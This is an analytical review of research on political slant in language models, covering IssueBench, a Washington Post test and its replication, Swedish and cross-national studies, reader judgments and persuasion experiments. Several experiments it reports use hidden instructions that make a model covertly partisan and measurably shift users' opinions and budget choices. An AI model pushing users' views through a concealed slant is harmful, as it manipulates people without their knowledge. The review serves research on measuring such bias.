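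Real users reveal a good deal about themselves through their vocabulary, their earlier questions and whatever a product remembers about them. If answers follow those signals, a supporter and an opponent of a carbon tax could ask the same model about it and each get an answer more favourable to their own side. Within each camp, people might still read nearly identical answers. This would divide the public as a partisan press does, while also narrowing what each side reads, as a single shared account does. Stray and colleagues hoped widely trusted neutral models would prevent an outcome much like this.

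The experiments don't show that this is happening. Most score only the stance of an answer, which could differ between two groups of users while the facts and arguments stay much the same. Fu and colleagues found that models left out one side's facts more often once they knew the user's identity or opinion, but their measure doesn't record which facts users on opposite sides received. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues warn that opposing users could get separate accounts, but they didn't compare chatbots with social media or newspapers, where people also find much that agrees with them. Most of the tests use a single exchange with an artificial user, and it is unknown how far answers drift over months of use with a product that stores what it learns about someone.

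An average score would not reveal whether a system tailors its answers to each user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes three systems that all score 5 out of 10 on abortion. One refuses every question, one gives everybody a balanced answer, and one tells liberals and conservatives what each group wants to hear. A user of the third system has no way to notice this, because the difference only appears when people with opposing views compare their answers.

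## What models write when asked about political issues

A forced-choice test shows which side a model picks, but not whether the model would present the question as settled. Replies limited to "agree" or "disagree" leave out the other side's reasons, so a model that would write a balanced essay looks the same as one that would write a one-sided essay. People also rarely ask a chatbot to choose between fixed answers. They ask for an essay, a speech or an explanation, where the model can include or omit each side's arguments.

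The drawback of free writing is that someone has to decide which side each text takes. A thorough test produces far too many texts for people to read, so researchers usually use a second language model for most of this work. That model makes mistakes. It may also have the same political lean as the model under test, in which case it could label a tilted text as balanced.

### How IssueBench turns real requests into a test

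The largest test of this kind, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), uses requests that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers started from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of conversations and used keyword filters and GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 about politics. They grouped these by meaning, discarded some clusters, including those of spam and very toxic prompts, and drew one issue from each of the remaining 212. The issues include "the legalization of marijuana", "the regulation of cryptocurrency" and "the Yugoslav Wars". Twenty-five concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as "murder" and "white supremacy".

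The writing tasks come from the same messages. Four graduate students went through 8,700 requests for writing help and replaced the topic of each with a blank. They deleted words that implied a side but kept spelling mistakes, such as "poeem". This produced 3,916 different templates, most of them for essays, stories, speeches and similar texts.

Each issue appears in three framings. The neutral framing names only the issue ("capitalism"), and the other two add a side ("capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Combining 212 issues, 3,916 templates and three framings gives 2,490,576 prompts. Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates in their experiments, which gave 636,000 prompts for each of ten models. They later found that about 250 templates would have given nearly the same results. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, plus DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini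 and GPT-4o-mini. All are now several generations old.

Every text goes into one of six categories, shown here with invented texts about a carbon tax:

| Category | What a text about a carbon tax would do |
|---|---|
| 1, only pro | Give reasons for the tax and mention no objection |
| 2, mostly pro | Argue for the tax and end with a line about household costs |
| 3, neutral or ambivalent | Describe the tax, or give both cases roughly equal room |
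| 4, mostly con | Argue against the tax but concede that it would cut emissions |
| 5, only con | Give objections and nothing else |
| Refusal | Decline to write about the tax |

The scale measures whose reasons a text includes, not whether the text uses loaded terms or unequal caveats, so a text in category 3 could still be slanted.

### How far to trust the classifier

Two members of Röttger's team labelled 500 texts by hand and disagreed on only 14. The team then tested 13 language models as classifiers on the same texts and chose Llama 3.1 70B, which reached a macro F1 of 0.77. For each category, F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of texts belonging to the category that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the six categories, and a perfect score is 1. After the experiments, the lead author labelled 900 more texts, and the model scored 0.78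 on them.

Most of the classifier's errors confuse "only" with "mostly". It labelled a pro text as con, or the reverse, in just 8 of the 1,400 cases. Errors about balance matter more for judging whether models present contested issues as settled. In the first set, people labelled 93 texts neutral and the classifier labelled only 65 neutral, which would make models look more one-sided than they are. In the second set, the counts were 157 and 156. The second set is the better guide because its texts come from the experiment itself, so the total number of balanced texts is probably about right, even though many individual labels are wrong. Neither check can detect errors that the classifier shares with the people who labelled the texts.

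### Which issues get one-sided texts

Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a clear tendency on an issue when at least half of its texts fall in the same category. The table gives the results of neutral prompts for the largest model from each maker. It adds the shares for "only" and "mostly" together when either reaches half on its own.

| Model | Issues with mainly pro texts | Issues with mainly balanced texts | Issues with mainly con texts | No clear tendency |
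|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 52 |
| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 78 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 | 63 | 46 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 41 |

Each of the ten models wrote consistently one-sided texts on 91 to 111 of the 212 issues (43–52%). That share overstates bias on contested questions, because the issues include 25 crimes and hateful ideologies, and hardly anyone wants a balanced essay on a subject like murder. If every model wrote consistently against all 25, the models were one-sided on 66 to 86 of the other 187 issues (35–46%).

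Some of those aren't contested either. GPT-4o-mini's most consistently favourable texts were about "helping the homeless", "environmental sustainability", "the reduction of carbon emissions", "gender diversity" and "the use of gender-inclusive language". Few people oppose the first two goals, though many oppose particular ways of reaching them. Cutting emissions is also closer to a goal than a policy, since someone can favour it while rejecting a carbon tax. But Americans disagree about gender-inclusive language itself, so a model that nearly always praises it is presenting a contested position as settled.

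The same model wrote almost only balanced texts about "the ethics of abortion". It can evidently write even-handedly about a bitter dispute, but it doesn't always do so. The phrasing may be part of the reason, since "the ethics of" suggests a discussion in a way that "the use of" doesn't. But it can't be the whole explanation, because texts about "the ethics of the death penalty" were clearly against it.

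Most of the favourable texts contain a caveat. "Mostly pro" was the majority category on 42 to 55 issues, depending on the model, and "only pro" on 4 to 14. The usual one-sided text therefore argues for one side and concedes a point near the end, which a reader could easily mistake for balance.

### Moving a model off its default

Models usually take the side the prompt asks for. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when asked for them, and consistently negative ones on 197. Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B followed the requested side least often, doing so consistently on about 58% of issues. Almost no model took the opposite side in a majority of its texts on any issue. Models refused most requests for positive texts on up to 24 issues, but refused most requests for negative texts on no more than 4, probably because the positive requests include praising racism and domestic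 violence.

These figures understate how well the models follow the instruction. If 45% of a model's texts were "only pro" and 45% were "mostly pro", the model would be following the instruction 90% of the time, but it wouldn't count because neither category has a majority.

A model's default stance on an issue still affects what it writes when asked to argue a side. The more "only pro" texts a model wrote on an issue without being asked to take a side, the more it tended to write when asked to argue in favor (a correlation of 0.75), and the fewer "only con" texts it tended to write when asked to argue against (−0.58). Two people who request opposite essays about gender-inclusive language would probably both get what they asked for, but the opponent's essay is more likely to include the other side's points. GPT-4o-mini often hedged in this way, and most of its texts on 86 of the negatively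 framed issues were "mostly con".

### How alike the models are

To compare two models on an issue, Röttger and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Let *P* and *Q* be the shares of the two models' texts in each of the six categories, and let *M* be the average of *P* and *Q*. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), summed over the categories.

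The measure is 0 when two models distribute their texts identically across the categories and 1 when they have no category in common. Averaged over all the issues, models from the same family differed by less than 0.01, and the least similar pair, DeepSeek-V3 and one of the Qwen models, differed by less than 0.03.

Röttger and colleagues call this an extremely high degree of similarity, but an example suggests a more modest description. If one model's texts on an issue were 60% supportive and 40% balanced, and another's were 40% supportive and 60% balanced, the divergence would be 0.029. A user might well notice that difference after a few requests. However, a few issues with much larger gaps raise the average, so the models are closer on a typical issue than in this example, and most pairs of models are closer than the least similar pair.

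The two largest gaps between models concern China. Qwen and DeepSeek, the only Chinese model families tested, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models leaned clearly negative. Qwen and DeepSeek also wrote mostly positive texts about China's political system and almost never negative ones. On nearly every other issue, a user who switched to another company's model would have met the same stance, which is an example of homogenisation across models.

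### The comparison with American voters

Röttger and colleagues compared the models' texts with the votes of visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote yes or no on political questions and can state their party. Twenty of the 212 issues matched the site's questions. For each proposal, they subtracted the share of voters against it from the share in favour, which gives a number from −1 to +1, and did the same with the models' texts.

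Every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on at least 17 of the 20 issues. The average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On same-sex marriage, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, while Republican voters scored −0.24. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, but the models scored near −0.5. On eight issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, even though a model can write a balanced text, which counts as zero, while visitors to the website had to choose yes or no.

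The main weakness is the choice of issues, since the 20 used are those that happened to match. Visitors to a political website also aren't a random sample of voters. A different set of issues would give different distances, but it would have to be very different to close a gap of half a point, and the gap appears in models from every maker. DeepSeek-V3, whose texts about China's political system were very unlike those of the American models, was the closest to Democrats, at 0.25. Grok-3-mini was the closest to Republicans, but was still 0.72 away.

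Röttger and colleagues can't say what causes the models' political lean. They suggest that models may favour same-sex marriage because OpenAI and others train them to "encourage fairness and kindness", without intending to help any political party.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) of the Washington Post reports a smaller test of six newer models, run in June 2026. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the political questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and Schaul marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

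According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time, and was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers leaned left than right. The same was true of Arya's answers, although the right-wing social network Gab advertises Arya as built on conservative principles.

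Schaul asked every question five times, and the results were fairly stable. OpenAI said it could not replicate them. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, which matters a great deal.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication that removes the test's unusual features one at a time. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol's labels had matched 178 of the Post's 180.

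| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's instructions also told the models to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. Further trials suggested that the word "essay" mattered more than the reading level, perhaps because people expect an essay to argue a case, but the differences were within the margin of error. If genre does have this effect, it matters for every writing test, because IssueBench also includes many essays.

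Political lean in very short answers matters for voice assistants and the summaries above search results, although the essay dismisses 30-word answers as something almost no real user asks for. These products also have little room, so a model that drops the right-leaning argument first when space is short would show its lean there.

### What the objection to the scoring reaches

The last row of the table changes the questions rather than the instructions, keeping only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. Judging by the percentages, 19 of the Post's 30 questions passed. On the other 11, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in about 65% of its answers, even without a word limit. Those 11 include whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and the essay gives banning labour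 unions and authoritarian government as similar cases. The objection succeeds completely on this kind of question, because most conservatives would reject all three, and a model that argues against them is hardly taking the left's side.

The essay also objects that evidence sometimes favours positions the Post counted as left-leaning. It gives the example of tariffs, since there is ample evidence that they tend to do harm, which Republicans used to cite. It makes a similar point about climate change and vaccines. Reporting well-supported findings isn't bias under the epistemic criterion, but the objection covers only the factual part of these issues. Evidence on how tariffs affect prices doesn't settle whether a country should pay more to make its own steel.

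The wording of other questions favors one answer. One asks whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", and few conservatives would say they oppose academic freedom. A left-leaning score on that question reflects the wording at least as much as the model.

None of this accounts for the answers that Schaul singles out. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy, adopting single-payer health care and overturning the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending. It also argued against the death penalty. Evidence is relevant to each of these issues, but people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about the answer. The word limit may explain why the model left out one side, but not why it nearly always left out the same side.

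The Post's scoring can also miss a political lean. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, a model could mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. The essay used stricter scoring and asked the 19 questions without any of the Post's instructions. At least some preference for the left appeared in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5% of answers showed a preference for the left, and all of those gave right-leaning arguments real consideration. These results undermine the Post's 80% as a measure of how often ChatGPT leaves out a side, but they are better evidence that it has a preference.

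### Swedish issues and Swedish parties

Many Democratic Party positions that count as left-wing on an American scale would be unremarkable in other countries. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted IssueBench to the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They took most of their 107 policy proposals from online voter guides, which also record the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. They translated 77 of the IssueBench templates and used the same three framings to prompt six models, which wrote about 148,000 texts in Swedish.

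The position score runs from −2 (only con) to +2 (only pro) and is averaged over the 77 tasks. The Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, were nominally closest to every model, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. For Grok, the centre-right Moderates were practically as close. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) described this as a tendency towards the middle of Swedish politics.

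The distances can't support a claim about the political middle. The voter guides code each party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be 1 point from a party with a mild position and 2 points from one with a strong position. On average, it would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whether left or right. All 48 distances Bruinsma and colleagues report lie between 1.45 and 1.92, within the range such a model would produce.

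The neutral framing is also not very neutral, since an instruction to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro already specifies a side. The tasks also include manifestos and opinion pieces. No model wrote mostly con texts on any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though few people would support both. They also averaged +0.63 on making children eligible for prison sentences. These scores mostly show that the models wrote in favour of whatever the prompt proposed.

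ChatGPT's model followed the direction of the prompt least, with mainly balanced texts on 77 proposals. Grok followed it most, with mainly "only pro" texts on 50. Part of Grok's support for tougher policies on migration and crime may therefore be compliance, which makes that support hard to interpret. Compliance doesn't explain Grok's score of −0.46 on the third legal gender, which went against the direction of the prompt. Grok also ranked the proposals differently from the other models. Its average correlation with them was 0.63, while the other five had averages between 0.77 and 0.82, and a general habit of agreeing more strongly wouldn't lower a correlation. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to Elon Musk's wish for Grok to reflect his views more closely. The texts can't confirm the cause, but they show that a developer can end up with a model that doesn't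 share the others' stances.

When the prompts asked for a side, the models usually complied. Bruinsma and colleagues found that 83–93% of texts were "only" or "mostly" positive when the prompt asked for a positive text, and 97–99% were "only" or "mostly" negative when it asked for a negative one. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled all the texts. It classifies English texts well, but two people had yet to check a sample of its Swedish labels when the study came out.

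Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Democratic lean in IssueBench because Sweden is generally to the left of the United States. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, worded their issues differently and measured distance in different ways. IssueBench alone gives cleaner evidence that the reference population matters. The same texts were 0.25–0.29 from Democrats, 0.33–0.42 from all American voters on the website and 0.72–0.81 from Republicans. The LessWrong essay makes a related point about health care. Companies offer the same model in Houston, Toronto and London, but many conservatives in Toronto and London accept an argument for publicly funded health care that sounds left-wing in Houston.

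### Disputes between countries

Many political questions don't divide the left from the right. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them outside Western party politics, such as Kashmir, Crimea and the blockade of Qatar. The models took a side in almost every case. All nine took the same side on 11 of the issues. For example, they sided with Greece against Turkey over the Aegean islands and with the Palestinians against Israel.

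DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's position on all five questions about minorities, Xinjiang, Tibet and the South China Sea, while the other models mostly opposed it. On Kashmir, eight models sided with India, but seven of them gave the opposite answer to at least one of three rewordings of the question, so their agreement is weak evidence of a consistent position.

Only part of what Alali and colleagues studied counts as free writing. Some of the questions ask which side is justified and list two countries to choose from, which makes a balanced answer less likely. Some of the issues are also not contested, such as whether women should have the same rights as men. The study is more informative about the effect of language. When a dispute involved two countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt was in. Changing the language affected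 the answers more than any other change to the prompt that the researchers tried.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) separates the effect of language from that of the developer's country. It adapts the IssueBench method to 60 issues from American and Chinese news, using 36,000 prompts in parallel English and Chinese versions to test four models, two American and two Chinese. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the prompt's language affected the stance more than the model's origin did. On American governance and foreign policy, origin was the better predictor.

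The language of a prompt can also change a model's answers without making them favour the people who speak it. Barmettler gave models the official texts of Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on half. In German, Mistral voted yes on 17% of proposals. In Romansh, it refused to answer many and voted yes on 82% of the rest. The differences between the models' German and French votes showed no relation to the differences between German-speaking and French-speaking voters. When a language has few speakers, a model's answers may change simply because it was trained on little text in that language.

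The evidence so far is consistent with models from different developers leaning the same way on the domestic issues that divide American parties, but not on disputes involving a developer's own government. On Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire, Chinese and Western models also took similar positions when asked in German. The results for DeepSeek and Grok show that a developer's circumstances or choices can move a model away from the others.

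### Is the lean an artefact of forced choice?

Some critics of questionnaire audits suspect that the format itself produces the left lean these audits find. Röttger and colleagues found in earlier work that models often take different positions when they must pick an option than when they write freely. If models leaned left only when forced to choose, the audits would be a poor guide to the text users read.

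In Barmettler's study, models leaned left on a questionnaire of general policy questions but agreed with centrist parties on referendums about specific bills. Both tests were forced choices, so if the format alone produced a left lean, the referendums should have shown it too. Because the tests differed in their material, the study shows that a measured lean depends on what the auditor asks about.

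IssueBench is evidence against the strong version of the claim. The models it tested wrote essays, speeches and poems, and although they could give a balanced answer or refuse, they still came out much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The lean is also hard to attribute to deference towards an academic auditor, Törnberg and Schimmel's main explanation for questionnaires, because a misspelt request for a poem doesn't look like a survey. IssueBench doesn't rule out that a model might infer sympathy from the choice of topic, since people who want a text about gender-inclusive language may tend to favour it.

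Another reply to the LessWrong essay makes a weaker version of the claim, which holds up better. It argues that forcing a model to agree or disagree brings out tendencies that the model may compensate for when it has room to write. The results for GPT-5.5 fit this well, since its share of left-only answers fell from 80% to 34% as the instructions were removed. The compensation was incomplete, because most of its longer answers still favored the left even when they gave both sides. Claude Opus 4.8 compensated more fully.

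The direction of the lean, measured against American parties, therefore doesn't depend on forced choice. Its size depends on the length and genre of the text, the wording of the issue, and whether the scorer counts missing arguments or judges the overall preference. For the same model on the same 19 questions, without any of the Post's instructions, the share of left-leaning answers was 16% when scored by missing arguments and 73% when scored by overall preference.

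## How readers judge the slant and how their opinions move

In the writing tests, researchers, a journalist or other language models decided which way an answer leaned. Ordinary readers may see the same answer differently, and an answer they see as slanted may not change their minds. Some experiments therefore ask readers to judge the slant, while others measure whether people's opinions change after they read a model's text or talk to the model.

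### Asking readers which way an answer leans

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics including birthright citizenship, school vouchers and the death penalty. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The readers compared models head to head without knowing which model had written which answer. The Washington Post later reused the researchers' questions.

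Comparing two answers shows which leans further, but not whether either leans at all. If every model leaned left, the mildest would look like the most right-wing of the set. Direct judgments of slant provide a neutral point to measure from. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall explains that readers say whether they find an answer slanted and in which direction, and the researchers average these judgments to score each model.

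Suppose 50 of 100 readers choose "leans Democratic" (−1), 30 choose "not slanted" (0) and 20 choose "leans Republican" (+1). The average score is −0.30. An average of 0 could mean that nobody saw a slant, or that half the readers saw a Democratic slant and half a Republican one. The average is hard to interpret without a breakdown by party.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in those of Elon Musk's xAI. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok scored as the most left-leaning. That ranking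 is out of date, since Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test of June 2026.

When asked about the death penalty, a model from Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish it because execution gives people no second chance and life is always valuable. Readers judged this answer left-leaning. It presented a contested position as settled by giving only one side's reasons, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged an answer on the same topic from Amazon's Nova to be fairly right-leaning and one from Gemini to be neutral.

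### Does the score describe the text or the reader?

A committed partisan may see a balanced text as hostile to their side, so the slant they perceive could reflect their own politics more than what the model wrote.

If a text's true position is *t*, with negative numbers on the left, and readers' own politics distorts their judgment by *k*, Republicans perceive *t* − *k* and Democrats perceive *t* + *k*. A balanced text (*t* = 0) therefore looks left-leaning to Republicans and right-leaning to Democrats. Both groups see a left lean only when the text is left of center by more than the distortion, or *t* < −*k*. For example, if Republicans scored a text at −0.5 and Democrats scored it at −0.1, *t* would be −0.3 and *k* would be 0.2.

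Agreement between partisans therefore matters. In the first round, Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. Republicans saw a stronger lean, so readers' politics clearly affected the scores, but those politics can't explain why Democrats also saw a left lean. The agreement was weaker in the later round, when Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five major models. For the other two, the Republican judgment alone is poor evidence about the text.

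The calculation assumes that both parties distort equally, and it can't remove an expectation they share. Hiding the models' names prevents a company's reputation from influencing readers, but not the reputation of chatbots in general. By 2025, many Americans had heard that chatbots lean left.

Agreement among readers that an answer is slanted doesn't show that it is inaccurate or unfair. Readers of both parties might call a correct statement slanted if it helps one side. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing topics on which people can agree about the facts and still disagree about values. Hall accepts that what users consider neutral may be wrong, and that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant.

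Hall reports in Free Systems that models' ratings of political bias frequently differ from those of Americans reading the same text, which is a problem for automated scoring. IssueBench checked its classifier against researchers' labels, but members of the public may judge the same texts differently.

### What a request for neutrality changed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to answer from a neutral stance. Readers judged these answers less slanted and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to consider using the model. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

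The new answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". On the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer also gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that states remain divided. Because the instruction changed tone and content together, the experiment can't show which one readers responded to. If they responded mostly to tone, a developer could raise its scores just by adding hedges.

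In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted. People evidently don't just want a chatbot to repeat their own party's views, at least when rating answers for a survey. But readers who like an answer may also be quicker to call it fair, which could explain part of the pattern.

### Models with instructions to take a side

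Whether people notice a slant doesn't determine whether it persuades them. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans. Hidden instructions made GPT-3.5 behave as a liberal, a conservative or a neutral assistant, and participants didn't know that any version was biased.

In one task, participants used a model to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, and rated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after. The researchers compared participants who used a biased model with those who used the neutral one. On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative model moved Democrats towards support. Their odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral model (coefficient 0.98). The liberal model moved members of both parties the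 other way.

In another task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect, although the researchers had no control over who recognised it. They measured opinions and budgets straight after the conversations, so the experiment can't show whether the changes lasted.

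In later, much larger experiments, researchers told the models outright to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models campaign for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on two issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Aldahoul and colleagues, who compared models' floor votes with those of members of Congress, also ran a persuasion experiment in which they told some models to argue a side.

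| Experiment | People | Comparison | Effect straight after the conversation | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 in the UK | People who had no persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, for the four models in the last of three studies | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | Voters in three countries | Models campaigning for opposite candidates | Larger than is typical for video advertisements | About a third remained after more than a month |
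| Chen, Kalla and Le, first study | 12,988 in the US | An unrelated video or a blank page | 20 percentage points more support for the tuition policy; 14 points more opposition to the minimum wage | None |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | 1,523 in the US | The same models without instructions to argue | 10.6 percentage points more agreement with the model's side | None |

The effects in the table are on different scales. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged people's ratings, so someone who moves from 49 to 52 contributes three points. Chen, Kalla and Le counted how many people ended up on one side, so a small move across the middle counts as much as a large one. The 20 points they found are therefore not evidence that newer models persuade twice as well.

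Chen, Kalla and Le also compared the models with campaign advertising. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the models raised it by 20.3. The planned minimum-wage video appeared as a blank page because of a technical fault, so they took the minimum-wage comparison from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The videos also gave people less material than the conversations did. The median conversation ran to seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 614 words.

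A single message had a substantial effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word argument written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation was more persuasive than these messages, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved readers by about 7 points. A one-off answer resembles these messages more than it resembles a debate, but the models wrote the messages to persuade.

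Much of a model's persuasive effect seems to come from the facts it supplies. In Hackenburg's experiments, models told to supply information moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But when Chen, Kalla and Le used the same information prompt, it had no overall advantage, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. Ordinary chatbot answers also consist mostly of facts, so a one-sided selection of them could persuade without any appeal to emotion. These experiments don't show how often that happens, because each model was told which side to take.

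Experiments also differed in what participants knew about the model. Those in the election studies knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of expecting bias. In that study, ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans whose view on an economic question differed from the consensus among economists. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT persuaded people across issues and parties, but the warning weakened the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warning at random, so their result is better evidence than Fisher and Feng's comparison of people who did or didn't spot a bias. A reputation for political slant could therefore make people less willing to accept a true correction.

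### Models giving their ordinary answers

People who ask a chatbot about a carbon tax rarely get a model instructed to persuade them. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues tested the same models with and without such instructions. Each participant considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the software randomly assigned a three-minute conversation with a conservative or liberal model, a conversation with a model told to present both sides, or no conversation. Some of the conservative and liberal models were told to argue for their side, while the others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

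Models behaving naturally had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and the top of the confidence interval is about 1.4 points at the paper's conversion rate. The result therefore rules out a large effect, but not one the size of a weak campaign advertisement's, since advertisements moved immediately measured vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points in the studies that Aldahoul and colleagues cite. The balanced conversation also had no detectable effect compared with no conversation.

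An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result, from an experiment with 1,500 respondents in early 2025. People who discussed a topic with a chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to share its measured position, even though they mostly asked it for information. The newer experiment deserves more weight because the researchers randomly assigned models from both sides and tested their hypotheses on data they had not used to design the experiment.

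The null result could mean that people resist a slant, or that the conversations contained little of it. Aldahoul and colleagues sorted the models into sides by their survey answers, but a model that picks a conservative option on a survey may still write a balanced reply. They also gave five newer models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Three other models judged the replies and, by majority vote, rated 64–80% of them neutral. Among the rest, liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The judges agreed only modestly, but the results suggest that most ordinary replies would do little to push a reader in either direction.

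Ordinary conversations can still change opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Three quarters discussed a set of policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the chat. Those who discussed the proposals changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points on American policy and 1.30 points on AI chatbots, and about 44% of them said the conversation had changed their views. The averages combine movements in both directions and include some random variation between the two ratings.

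Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a representative sample reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the political chats, but not after the chats about travel, so the content of the conversations had some effect. It is less clear whether that effect was good, because, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, two very different processes can move averages in the same direction.

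The two experiments can both be right. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether people moved towards a particular model's side, using a yes-or-no answer on subjects where most people already have a view. Hewitt and colleagues used a finer scale and counted movement in any direction, and more than half of their proposals concerned chatbots, on which few people have a settled opinion. Familiarity may also explain an odd result in Fisher and Feng's experiment. On obscure topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans so far to the left that the liberal model had no further effect. Every participant talked to a model, so the shift might have come from the slant of the neutral answers or from learning what the policy was.

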